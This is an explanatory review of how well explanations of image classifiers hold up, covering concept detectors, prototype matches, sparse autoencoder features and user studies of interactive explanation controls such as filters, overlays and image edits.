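An explanation that attributes the answer "bathroom" to a toilet assumes that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this assumption by training a simple detector for each concept on features from a standard network. They compared how well the detectors recognised the concepts with how well classifiers recognised the classes.

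The team ranked all images by a detector's score and measured the ranking with average precision, which rises towards 100% as the images that contain the concept move to the top. Average precision favours common concepts, so they used a normalised version that treats every concept and class as equally rare, at 1 in 365 images for scenes and 1 in 200 for birds.

| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
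|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The same problem affected concepts that an existing method, IBD, had chosen as most important. The team took IBD's top five concepts for each of ten random scenes, and every scene had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the scene itself. Bathroom scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

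The normalisation makes the detectors look worse than they are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of crested birds and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 30% of the birds have crests, 87% of the birds it flags are crested. If only 1 in 200 has a crest, that falls to about 7%. A score of 2.3% on this scale therefore doesn't mean that the detector is useless in practice. The comparison with classes is still informative, since their scores are adjusted in the same way. But the class scores came from networks trained to recognise those classes, while the concepts only had a simple detector on top of existing features, which gave the classes an advantage.

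Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can only be correct if its concepts are easy to learn, and they recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. This rule seems too strict because a classifier can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer. If five independent cues are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 94% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms better than toilets and still use toilets as evidence. The rule would also remove most of the concepts in CUB.

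Before showing a concept, a developer can test on new images how well the network's features predict it. A low score is best treated as a warning, and the developer can drop concepts that the features predict little better than guessing. An easily recognised concept may still have nothing to do with the network's answer. For example, "sky" is easy to detect in bird photos, but a good bird classifier should ignore it.

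### Whether a concept's score depends on the concept

The scores in a concept bottleneck model can have the wrong names, although these models seem safer because their concept list is part of the calculation. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Margeloiu and colleagues, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, for the finding that the concepts these models learn do not correspond to real-world concepts.

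In photos of male cardinals, a red crest always comes with a red body. A model that has to predict "red crest" can do so from the body, which is larger and easier to see. Its predictions would be correct for nearly every cardinal, so measuring their accuracy would not reveal that the model was using the body. A birdwatcher would discover this only with a bird that has a red body but no red crest, such as the male summer tanager.

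Hiding parts of the photo is a better test of what a concept means. Suppose a model gives "red crest" a score of 0.95 for a photo of a cardinal. If the score falls only to 0.90 when the crest is covered, but to 0.30 when the body is covered and the crest is left visible, the name is wrong, and "red body" would be closer. The test needs many photos and more than one way of covering the part, since a grey patch can itself affect the network. Photos that break the usual pattern, such as red birds without crests and brown birds with them, avoid this problem.

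### When a match inside the network doesn't look like one

Prototype-based explanations don't depend on names, but they rely on the assumption that patches the network treats as similar also look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) tested this assumption in both directions on three ProtoPNet models, each trained on CUB with a different backbone.

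In one experiment, they started with a photo that the network classified correctly and a prototype it matched sensibly, such as a head matched to a head. They then looked for a faint pattern of noise that would move the match to another part of the bird. With *O* for the cells of the original match, *T* for the cells of the new target and *s* for the similarity to prototype *p*, the program searched for noise that maximised

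$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}s(z,p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{z\in O}s(z,p)$$

The first term rises as the target becomes more similar to the prototype, and subtracting the second rewards noise that weakens the original match. The program adjusted the noise in 40 small steps and could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. In the example that gave the "Head on Stomach" experiment its name, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. The network still labelled all the altered photos correctly, so a user who checked only the labels would have seen nothing wrong.

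Noise like this doesn't occur by accident, because the program has to calculate it from the network's gradients. The experiment therefore shows that patches that look nothing alike can get a high similarity score, but not how often this happens in ordinary photos.

The other experiment tested a problem that real datasets may well have: image compression that differs between classes. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photos as JPEG files at 20% quality. After training, they measured how similar test photos of these species were to the best-matching prototype, with and without compression. The similarity was much lower for the uncompressed photos, although people can hardly see the difference.

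The networks had evidently learned to use traces of the compression as a clue to the species, and their accuracy also fell without the compression. A user who saw two matching heads in the explanation would reasonably have concluded that their shape or colour mattered, and could not have discovered the real reason by looking at the patches.

The team created the link between compression and species on purpose, so the result doesn't show that published bird models have this fault. But a similar link can arise when the classes come from different sources. If one hospital supplies most of the scans of a disease and saves them in its own format, a prototype could appear to show a lesion while the match depends on the format. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the medical case more dangerous, because most people can tell a bird's head from its stomach but can't easily judge a medical scan.

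A developer can check for both problems by making changes that people would consider irrelevant, such as saving the photo at another quality, resizing it or making it slightly brighter. The same prototypes should still match the same places with about the same similarity. If the cardinal's head match falls from 4.6 to 0.7 after compression, the match depends on something other than the head. The developer can also compare file formats, cameras and sources between classes before training. Training on altered images makes the matches more stable, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy.

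### Whether people see the similarity

Altered images can show that a match is unstable, but only people can judge whether the patches look alike. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the region it matched, then compared the ratings with the model's scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, so the model's scores were almost no help in predicting people's ratings.

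When the team asked participants to find the first step in ProtoTree's explanation that they disagreed with, they did no better than chance at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The tree structure wasn't the cause, since they answered 86.5% of the practice questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

The figures for ProtoPNet are harder to interpret. Its scores aren't comparable between photos, so Kim and colleagues used rank correlations, which were −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in two studies. Their wording suggests that a negative value would have meant agreement, as it would if rank 1 stood for the best match. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but the p-values are what one would expect from only about ten data points per study. With so few, the studies could easily have missed moderate agreement.

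Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised the way HIVE asked its questions. They argued that detailed rating scales are unreliable when people don't agree on what each point means, and that HIVE assumed every prototype was understandable in itself. HIVE also hid the similarity scores, sorted prototypes by class, which many of the models don't do, and covered only two prototype methods and one dataset. It used the rectangular boxes that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw by default, which can include much more than the area that produced the match, such as part of a bird when the match was with the leaves behind it.

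The point about rating scales is good, because people who use a scale differently would lower the correlation even if they saw the same similarities. The point about boxes is a stronger criticism of the original methods than of HIVE, since users of those methods would see the same boxes.

Davoodi and colleagues asked simpler questions and outlined only the areas with a strong match. They tested six prototype-based classifiers and ACE, which isn't a classifier itself, each on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and similar animals. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test saw two examples at a time and chose the better one, both or neither. In one experiment, they judged whether a prototype marked an identifying part of the subject and nothing else. In another, they judged whether a prototype and the region it matched showed the same thing. In a third, participants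 saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photo and guessed which class the model had predicted.

| Method | Prototype was acceptable | Match looked similar | Model's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
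| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The middle column supports HIVE's finding with a different method. For every model, participants accepted fewer than half of the matches, even though the researchers had picked the prototypes that mattered most for each photo. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because people comparing two good matches might choose the better one instead of "both". The contrast with the first column is still large. ProtoTree's prototypes were nearly always clear, but about two thirds of its matches didn't convince people, a problem that checking the prototypes alone would not have revealed.

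The high scores in the last column don't show that people understood the matches. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence percentage, so participants could find the answer by adding up the percentages for each number without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool was harder because its prototypes can belong to several classes. The researchers also left out photos where ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the model's answer. For ProtoPool, this would exclude most bird photos, because only 12% of its decisions on CUB stayed the same with ten prototypes.

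Davoodi and colleagues suggest that a model can be accurate even if its matches look wrong because it only has to place a photo closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of other classes. If a cardinal photo is at distance 5 from the nearest cardinal prototype and 9 from the nearest tanager prototype, the model correctly classifies it as a cardinal, although neither prototype is a close match. With a single prototype for each of the seven animal classes, TesNet was right about 88% of the time, but its prototypes had very little in common with the regions they matched. Using fewer prototypes makes an explanation shorter, but it can also make the matches worse.

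To check a prototype, a developer should show people its matches from many new photos, without class numbers or scores, and ask whether the prototype and each matched region show the same thing. If people reject most of the matches, the app shouldn't present the prototype as a reason for the model's prediction.

### Naming concepts that a program has found

Some methods try to find concepts in the classifier itself, without a list of names. ICE, CRAFT and FACE do this with non-negative matrix factorisation. The program collects the network's features for many images or image regions in a table *A* and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

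$$A\approx U\,W^{\top}$$

Each column of *W* describes one concept as a pattern of channels, and *U* records how strongly each concept is present in each image or region. The program chooses *W* and *U* to make the approximation as close as possible. This process uses no words, so the user gets "factor 1" and some highlighted regions, and has to guess what the regions share. That guess may not hold for the next photo. In an example from *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026), FACE's leading factor for electric guitars highlighted a different part of the guitar in each picture.

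Akash and colleagues developed language-anchored decomposition, which starts with the names. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, suggests 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. The program then takes photos of the class and draws a small red circle at one position after another, typically on a grid of 7 by 7. For each position, CLIP measures how well the circled photo fits each phrase. These values form a fixed table *S*, which replaces *U*, and the program only has to find *W*:

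$$\min_{W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-S\,W^{\top}\rVert^2$$

If CLIP matched "red crest" perfectly to the cells with crests and to no others, and no other phrase applied there, the pattern for "red crest" would be the network's average features in those cells. For a new photo, the program reuses *W* and calculates from the classifier's features how strongly each concept is present in each cell, without needing CLIP. The user gets a separate map for each phrase.

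Two tests checked whether the concepts mattered. The insertion test added the most important concepts back to an empty representation, and the deletion test removed them from a full one. Both measured how the classifier's performance changed, with higher scores being better. On 500 ImageNet classes, language-anchored decomposition scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion, while FACE scored 0.952 and 0.939. When the program could choose its own table instead of using CLIP's values, the deletion score fell to 0.507.

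Akash and colleagues conclude that language guides the method towards the patterns the classifier uses. Language clearly helped in this comparison, but FACE did better on deletion without any words, so language isn't necessary for finding such patterns. Repeating the experiment with phrases that don't fit the class would help show how much of the benefit comes from their meaning.

These tests also can't confirm that the names are right. If someone swapped the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after the program had finished, every score would stay the same. Like ConEx, the method would have trouble separating the colour of a crest from its shape. If the classifier uses something that none of the 25 phrases describes, the method may attribute it to the nearest phrases.

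A developer can test the names given to concepts or prototypes with a dataset in which people have outlined the parts of objects, such as Part-ImageNet. The map for "pointy ears" should cover ears in new photos, including photos of other animals, and stay blank where there are no ears.

### Tests of sparse autoencoders with people

A vision network might describe each patch of an image with 768 numbers, and a single number can be hard to name because it may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that converts these numbers into a much longer list, from which it can reconstruct the originals. It is trained to use only a few entries at a time, in the hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one thing. The features have no names, and people have to judge whether each one has a single meaning.

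In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset, each with 12,288 features. All reconstructed the original numbers well, accounting for at least 89% of their variation.

The team used an automated test to measure whether the features had recognisable meanings. A program describes small sections of images in words. A language model is given these descriptions, along with the strength of one feature in each section, and writes an explanation of what the feature seems to detect. It then uses this explanation to predict the feature's strength in other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strength. Averages for the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, so good reconstruction did not guarantee clear meanings. Seven common quality measures, including this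 one, mostly did not agree with each other. Only three pairs were strongly correlated, and two of these correlations went in the opposite direction from what theory predicts.

Low scores may partly be due to poor image descriptions, so the team also had people play the game. The results cover 16 participants and two features, which the language model had labelled "branches" and "water". Most participants gave similar names but found it harder to predict how strongly the features would respond to new images. They scored an average of 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water", compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Human and automated scores had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images, with a very wide plausible range of 0.13 to 0.87. Two features are too few to show that the automated score can replace people.

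Six further images didn't activate the feature at all. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these cases, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions. People should be able to predict from a good name when a feature will stay inactive as well as when it will respond. A useful test for any named concept is therefore to have one person write the name and another use it to predict the feature's response to new images, some of which don't contain the concept.

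Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, examine how features get misnamed. CLIP-Dissect, a common naming method, compares a feature's activity with descriptions of whole images, so it may name a feature "car" when the feature responds to licence plates. Benou and Riklin Raviv instead compare the feature with text at each location in the image.

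In one study, 32 people saw five images with the feature's active regions and chose between the new name, CLIP-Dissect's name, a random name and "none of the above". They preferred the new names. But the study included only 15 features, all chosen because the two methods disagreed about them, so it shows which method is better in such cases but doesn't measure how often the new names are right.

Benou and Riklin Raviv ran a more informative test, in which the correct names were known. They treated the outlines of 40 object parts from Part-ImageNet as perfect features and had the new method and CLIP-Dissect choose a name for each from 51 options. The new method named 18 parts correctly and CLIP-Dissect named 15, so both got more than half wrong even though they were given each part's exact location.

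Another part of the study tested the links the autoencoder learns between local features, which describe patches, and the global features they make up, which describe whole images. Participants judged whether a region highlighted by a local feature was a valid part of a named object. They accepted the autoencoder's links more often than links based on how frequently two features occurred together. The team drew the global features from the quarter most closely tied to a single class, so typical links may be less convincing.

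People can judge whether a region is part of a burrito, but not whether the model needed that region to recognise the burrito. Benou and Riklin Raviv tested whether a model relied on such parts by suppressing a local feature inside the outline of its corresponding part and measuring the drop in the model's probability for its answer. For "snake body", the average drop reached 16.7 percentage points. Suppressing the feature outside the outline had a much smaller effect, and suppressing random features had almost none. The model tested was a new classifier built on the autoencoder's features, so the result is only limited evidence about the network underneath.

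The two comparisons are still worth copying for other named concepts. For the cardinal, a developer would suppress "red crest" over the head, then over the rest of the photo, and then suppress unrelated features over the head. If the name fits and the classifier uses the crest, only the first change should lower the cardinal score by much.

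## Adding filters, labels on demand and image edits

An explanation with accurate names and convincing matches can still list too many of them, or leave a beginner searching the photo for the crest. One response is to give users controls. Panigrahi and colleagues sorted the complaints about static explanations into three groups and built a control for each: a filter for information overload, an overlay for the semantic-pixel gap, and image edits for limited exploration. They tried all three controls on heatmaps, concept lists and prototype matches with 24 people. Panigrahi's longer master's thesis adds details about the same study.

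### How the three controls work

The filter is a slider that hides or shows parts of the explanation by importance. For the cardinal, it might cut a list of eight concepts to the two with the longest bars, "red crest" and "black mask". With prototypes, it adds or removes matches. For heatmaps, the team replaced the colours with a plain mask that only separates more important areas from less important ones, because a mask on top of the colours would have made the bird hard to see. The slider makes this mask grow or shrink.

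When the user hovers over part of an explanation, the overlay adds what that type of explanation lacks. For a heatmap or a prototype match, it puts a dot on the nearest bird part and names the part in a box below. For a concept list, hovering over "black mask" puts a dot on the mask in the photo. Crossed-out concepts have no dot because they aren't in the photo.

Image edits, which researchers call counterfactuals, let the user change the bird and see what happens. Usually a program looks for the smallest change that would turn one label into another, then shows the result as a fixed picture. In this study, the user picked the change from drop-down menus for six bird parts. Each menu offered the part's original attribute and one random alternative, such as a blue wing instead of a red one. The photo changed after each choice, and so did the explanation and the label if the edit affected them.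 In an example from the thesis, changing the bird's back from solid to striped leaves the label the same and moves the heatmap slightly to the right, and it is hard to say what a user should conclude from that.

The overlay is an example of "details on demand", a principle from *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996), a paper about displays for large collections such as maps, film databases and medical records. The full rule is to show an overview first, let people zoom and filter, and give details when they select an item. Concepts that don't fit on the first screen are still one tap away, whereas simply shortening the explanation would remove them. Shneiderman based the rule on experience rather than experiments, having rediscovered it in one project after another, and called it only a starting point.

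### What participants did and how they rated it

The 24 participants formed four groups of six, one for each combination of high or low knowledge of machine learning and of birds. "High" meant at least a course or some practical experience. All had an academic or research affiliation, so even the six who knew little about either subject may differ from typical app users.

Each person tried all 12 explanations (three types, each presented in four ways) during a video call of 90 to 100 minutes. They had about two minutes for each and saw a different bird every time. They then ranked the three most and three least important parts of the bird according to the explanation. They could consult a guide to the names of bird parts throughout. The task was meant to make people engage with the explanations. The published results consist of ratings, rankings, interview comments and observations, and don't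 include scores for the task.

At the end, participants compared the four presentations, taking all three explanation types together:

| What participants judged | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| "There was too much information provided" | Image edits worse than static, filters and overlays (p < .01); filters worse than static (p = .015) |
| "It was difficult to connect the explanation to parts of the photo" | Overlays better than static, filters and image edits (p < .01) |
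| Difficulty of understanding the model | None |
| General preference | Overlays ahead of static (p < .01) and image edits (p = .02) |
| Usefulness for learning about a new species | Overlays ahead of static (p < .01) |

The results are clearest for overlays, and the interviews match the ratings. Eighteen participants liked them, and eight found them a quick way to identify bird parts even though they had the guide. One said that overlays contained more than the static version but that it "doesn't feel like more information".

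The evidence on filters conflicts. Twelve participants said that the slider made explanations less overwhelming, and Panigrahi and colleagues' conference poster quotes one who liked being able to "progressively add and take away information". Yet participants rated filters worse than static explanations for showing too much. Four participants said that filters provided more information but not an overwhelming amount, which could reconcile the two findings. Others may also have rated whether there was more information instead of whether there was too much, and the paper describes the result as "more information". Alternatively, the slider may have helped half of the participants and burdened the rest with an extra control to operate. Either way, this study doesn't prove that filters reduce overload.

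The filters also differed from the static versions in more than hiding items. The heatmap filter omitted the colour scale, which may have lowered the overall ratings for filters. But the filters also sorted the bird parts by importance. Six participants appreciated not having to compare the scores themselves, though sorting a static list can provide the same benefit.

Participants were more favourable about image edits in interviews than in their ratings. Twenty found the edits useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six liked being able to turn the bird into another species. But the ratings for understanding the model did not differ significantly between presentations. In the thesis, the statement participants rated is "It was difficult to understand why the model produced this explanation". The paper's appendix lists a statement about reading difficulty instead, but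 the paper's results refer to understanding the model, so the thesis wording is probably right. If so, participants may have learned something about the model without finding the particular explanation any clearer. A study of 24 people could also have missed a modest difference.

Sixteen participants were confused by the static concept lists, and six of them reached a more accurate interpretation by editing the photo. One changed the colour of a bird part, watched the bars, and worked out what the crossed-out concepts meant. All six came from the groups that knew birds well, so this benefit may depend on knowing which changes to try. A clearer legend might have helped more of the 16 with less effort.

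### Sixty-four photos from six menus

Twelve participants found image edits overwhelming, including five of the six who knew little about either machine learning or birds. The number of possible photos helps to explain why. Each of the six menus has two settings, so the number of combinations is

$$2^6 = 64$$

One of these is the original photo. Someone who wanted to see all 64 in two minutes would have less than two seconds for each. Changing one part at a time, and restoring it before changing the next, gives only seven photos: the original and six edits. That leaves about 17 seconds for each. The gap widens quickly as a designer adds menus or options:

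| Menus | Options per menu | All combinations | One edit at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 729 | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 11 |

Most participants avoided combining edits without being told to. In 61 of the 72 trials with image edits, participants made one edit at a time and set the menu back to the original before trying another. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the interface could enforce this practice, so that each change in the explanation has a single cause.

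The suggestion is sensible, but it may help less than the arithmetic implies. People were already working this way in 85% of trials, yet half of them found the edits overwhelming and 11 had trouble separating the effects. One participant on the poster called it "a little daunting to see basically everything change". Even a single edit can change the photo, the label and the whole explanation, and because the earlier version disappears, users have to compare the two from memory. Showing the original and edited versions side by side, with the changed bars marked, might help these users more than restricting the menus.

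Making one edit at a time can also hide cues that stand in for each other. Suppose a classifier can recognise a cardinal by either its crest or its red body, and gives these invented scores:

| Photo | Score for "cardinal" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Crest flattened | 0.85 |
| Body brown | 0.80 |
| Both edits | 0.20 |

A user who tries the edits separately sees small drops of 0.05 and 0.10 and may decide that neither part matters much. If the effects simply added up, making both edits would give 0.75. The difference between the real score and this expected one is called the interaction:

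$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{crest}) - f(\text{body}) + f(\text{original}) = -0.55$$

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a classifier that relies on two cues. It explains that editing one cue leaves the other pointing to the original class, and that whether the classifier's answer changes is close to random. A user who sees no change could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the edited cue.

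A developer can look for such cases by computing the scores for all 64 photos before anyone uses the tool. The interface can then offer single edits by default and add a pair only where the interaction is large. Offering every pair would add only 15 photos, for a total of 22.

### Whether a labelled picture would do as well

The overlay added part names, which the static heatmaps and prototype matches lacked. Its good rating could therefore come from having the names, from seeing them linked to the photo, or from seeing them only on request. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed to also test the same picture with every name always printed beside its part.

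*Mireille Bétrancourt's home page* summarises two older experiments on illustrated documents that compared three layouts: text in a separate area of the screen, text next to the relevant part of the picture, and text in pop-ups that appeared when the user acted. People performed better with text next to the picture than with separate text, and better still with pop-ups, without needing more time. *How Can Positive Effects of Pop-Up Windows on Multimedia Learning Be Explained?* also found benefits both from placing text near the picture and from making it interactive. It attributes the benefit of interactivity to pop-ups not always being visible, which leaves less to process visually.

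These findings suggest that a static labelled picture would provide part of the overlay's benefit, and that showing labels on request would add to it. How much it would add for bird photos is unknown, but it is probably little for a photo with three labels and more for one with 15, where permanent labels would cover the bird. The experiments measured how well people learned from documents, not whether they could judge a classifier's answer.

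The labels also have to be in the right place. CUB includes hand-marked part locations, but a birdwatcher's new photo doesn't, so an app would need a program to find the parts. The user study of *LLEXICORP* suggests that less important concepts are harder to locate. Participants agreed less often with the highlighted locations, and found the explanation less useful, for concepts ranked second to fifth than for the top-ranked one. An overlay that puts the dot for "mask" on the bill would teach a beginner the wrong word, so it is better to leave out parts that the program can't locate reliably.

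Even a correct part name doesn't tell the user whether the part's colour or its shape mattered to the model, or help them judge what is there. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to look for warning signs in photos of skin lesions, one participant couldn't judge the diameter without a threshold, and another couldn't judge symmetry without a clear boundary. A label reading "border" would not have helped either participant, but a scale bar or an outline might have. For the cardinal, the overlay could show the crest beside the head of a similar species.

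Of the three controls, only image edits can show which property of a part mattered. A user could turn the crest brown while keeping its shape, then flatten it while keeping it red, and see which change lowers the model's score for "cardinal". This works only if the edits make the intended changes.

### From mock-ups to real image edits

Panigrahi and colleagues used mock-ups to control what participants saw. According to the thesis, they generated the heatmaps with Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CUB. As in the Merlin interviews, mock-ups can't show whether people would reach correct conclusions about a working classifier. The team also chose only photos that the classifier labelled correctly with a confidence above 0.99. Participants therefore always started with a correct prediction, so the study provides no evidence about whether any of the controls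 helps people catch mistakes.

A working tool would need an image generator to make the edits, and generators may change more than the user asked for. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an existing method that put dark patches on some women's chins when it turned young faces into old ones, because beards and age go together in the photos of men. Similarly, if a user asks for a cardinal with a brown crest, the generator might make the body brown too, because cardinals with brown crests are mostly female. The cardinal score would then fall partly because of the body, but the user would attribute the whole drop to the crest.

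Developers can check how concentrated a change is. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* does this by passing the original and the edited photo through a separate network and comparing the features it produces. With Δ for the list of *n* differences, the measure, called Hoyer sparsity, is

$$H(\Delta)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert\Delta\rVert_1/\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

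The first norm adds up the sizes of the differences, and the second is the square root of the sum of their squares. The sparsity is 1 if only one feature changed and 0 if all of them changed equally. With four features and differences of 3, 4, 0 and 0, the norms are 7 and 5, which gives a sparsity of 0.6. A low value suggests that the edit affected too much, but someone still has to look at the photos because even a high value doesn't guarantee that the right thing changed.

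Looking at the edits also matters because users can't learn much from a change they can barely see or one that would never occur. In the same paper's examples, two methods that automatically search for edits changed most of the classifier's answers with faint, low-contrast alterations. Another often changed the answers with masks and textures that don't belong on a real face.

Even accurate edits could mislead people who use them selectively. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believed. A birdwatcher convinced that wing bars matter could try combinations of edits until one moves the heatmap to the wing.

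Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found signs of this with other kinds of data. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or identified people's professions from short biographies. Some could change the input and see how the AI's prediction changed. These interactive explanations didn't improve participants' decisions, although people doing the reoffending tasks found the AI's assistance more useful with them. In an exploratory analysis of those tasks, people with interactive explanations were more likely to focus on age and race and less likely to identify the features that mattered most in the AI's calculation. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

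People have stronger preconceptions about race and age than about wing bars, so the effect may be weaker for birds. More encouragingly, *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 studies, found that interactive explanations improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of people and AI, but took more time. Results on cognitive load and overconfidence conflicted.

### Building the controls

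Panigrahi and colleagues recommend designing a good static default view, avoiding controls that affect each other, and limiting the number of possible edits and results. The table lists these as steps, adds Shneiderman's advice on history, and gives a sign of failure for each step.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Choose a default view that is sufficient for a first reading | People who never touch a control can't say what the main reason was |
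| Sort the items and let the filter start from the default view | Most people move the slider to the same new position |
| Add labels on demand for parts that the program locates reliably | People point to the wrong part when asked where a concept is |
| Offer one edit at a time and restore the original before the next | People can't say which edit changed the label |
| Limit the edits to a number that people can try in the time they have | People stop before trying edits that would have changed their conclusion |
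| Show the original beside the edited version and keep a history | People repeat edits they have already made |

The default view deserves the most work because many people will see nothing else. Participants used the controls in 214 of 216 trials, but they were instructed to. In an app, people have to decide that exploring is worth the effort, and half of the Merlin users said they would not make much extra effort. Labels should also open with a tap, since phone users can't hover with a mouse.

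Hiding details behind a control may not make a long explanation less tiring. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) compared summaries with detailed descriptions of the data used to train an AI system, and tested progressive disclosure, which reveals information in steps. Their 32 participants felt they learned more with progressive disclosure, but it did not effectively reduce their cognitive load. They preferred the detailed versions even though these increased the load.

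The study's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), is more positive than the published abstract, which is safer to rely on. The project page reports that detailed explanations given in steps imposed about the same load as summaries. It also describes four separate groups, which would mean only about eight people in each, too few for either account to settle the question. The explanations were about training data for a property recommendation tool, and image explanations may work differently.

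Speed is another constraint. Shneiderman's goal was to update the display within 100 milliseconds of the user moving a slider. Filters and labels can easily meet this goal because the app has already calculated everything they show, but generating an edited photo may take much longer. With only six edits, the app can prepare them in the background while the user reads the label, which would be much harder with 64 combinations.

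The choice of edits also affects what people can learn. Panigrahi and colleagues picked the alternative attributes at random, so a user could test a combination that no real bird has. For a cardinal, features of species that people confuse with it would be more useful, such as the summer tanager's uncrested head.

Software can help developers find informative edits. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that runs its own experiments on a classifier. It can generate images or edit existing ones from written instructions, change one aspect at a time, and check the classifier's confidence after each change. A developer could use such an agent to try hundreds of edits and select a few for the interface. These should include some that have no effect, because users who see only edits that change the classifier's confidence may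 conclude that it reacts to everything.

A follow-up study should compare the interactive controls with the best static version, either a sorted list or a labelled picture with the same names. It should also be much larger and include images that the classifier misidentified. Panigrahi and colleagues had 72 trials for each presentation, all with birds that the classifier had identified correctly.

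## Letting users redirect the model and see its new answer

The menus that Panigrahi and colleagues tested offered a few prepared edits to a photo. Other tools let users change the photo in ways that nobody planned, choose which parts of it the classifier uses, or correct the concepts it has predicted. The model then runs again and gives a new answer.

### The case against fixed pictures

In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) argue that static heatmaps give people a false sense of understanding. Most people expect a smile detector to use the mouth, so a heatmap that highlights the mouth seems to confirm that the detector works properly. But the map can't show whether the mouth's shape or colour mattered, as with the cardinal's crest.

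The tool lets users change a picture with StyleGAN2, an image generator, and see how the classifier responds. StyleGAN2 builds a picture in layers, and a list of numbers called a style controls each layer. The program first searches for the style that best reproduces the user's photo. The user then mixes in styles from other pictures at some of the layers, for example to add makeup or change the hair. The classifier scores each new picture from −1 ("not smiling") to 1 ("smiling"), and the interface sorts the pictures by score. The user can explore the classifier's decision boundary, which separates the two labels, by finding changes that move the score across zero.

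For the smile detector, four heatmap methods highlighted mainly the mouth and partly the eyes. Yet closing the mouth barely lowered the score for two faces. On another face, darker skin and hair turned an uncertain answer into a confident "not smiling", and moderate makeup turned it into a confident "smiling". Kirchler and colleagues suspect the training photos are the cause, because female celebrities at public events are more likely to both wear makeup and smile.

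They also probed models that estimate age and perceived gender, for which the heatmaps were mostly inconclusive. Grey hair raised the estimated age, while glasses made little difference. The gender model seemed to rely on hairstyle and facial hair. A flower classifier distinguished oxeye daisies from Californian poppies mostly by colour, but it classified one flower with a daisy's colours and a poppy's shape as a poppy.

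These examples show that a heatmap can leave out important influences, but they are weaker evidence that users need interactive tools. Kirchler and colleagues chose the edits themselves, examined only a handful of faces per model, and ran no user study. Their readers also learn about the makeup from a fixed row of pictures, so a static set of well-chosen comparisons might work just as well.

Users could also draw the wrong conclusion from a single photo. Darker skin made no difference to the smile score on some faces, and makeup lowered it on one. The generator sometimes made unwanted changes, such as enlarging the eyes of the face with darker skin. It needs at least several thousand training images and works best on standardised pictures such as cropped faces, so it would have more difficulty with birds half hidden by leaves.

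### Choosing which patches the classifier uses

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) reports a user study of whether redirecting a model helps. The study used CHM-Corr, a bird classifier that finds the 50 training photos most similar to a new one. It divides the new photo into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, compares them with the corresponding patches in those 50 photos, and chooses a species from the matches. Its static explanation shows five training photos of that species and marks the patches that match best.

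CHM-Corr++ adds a grid on which the user selects patches. The classifier then repeats the comparison with only those patches and shows its new answer and explanation. In one example, CHM-Corr used patches from a cardinal's body and answered "summer tanager". When the user included the beak, the answer changed to "cardinal".

Eighteen machine-learning experts, mostly Master's and PhD students, made 1,400 decisions in sets of 20. They had to accept or reject the model's original answer, which was wrong for half of the 600 photos. With the interactive version, they tried about two selections per photo.

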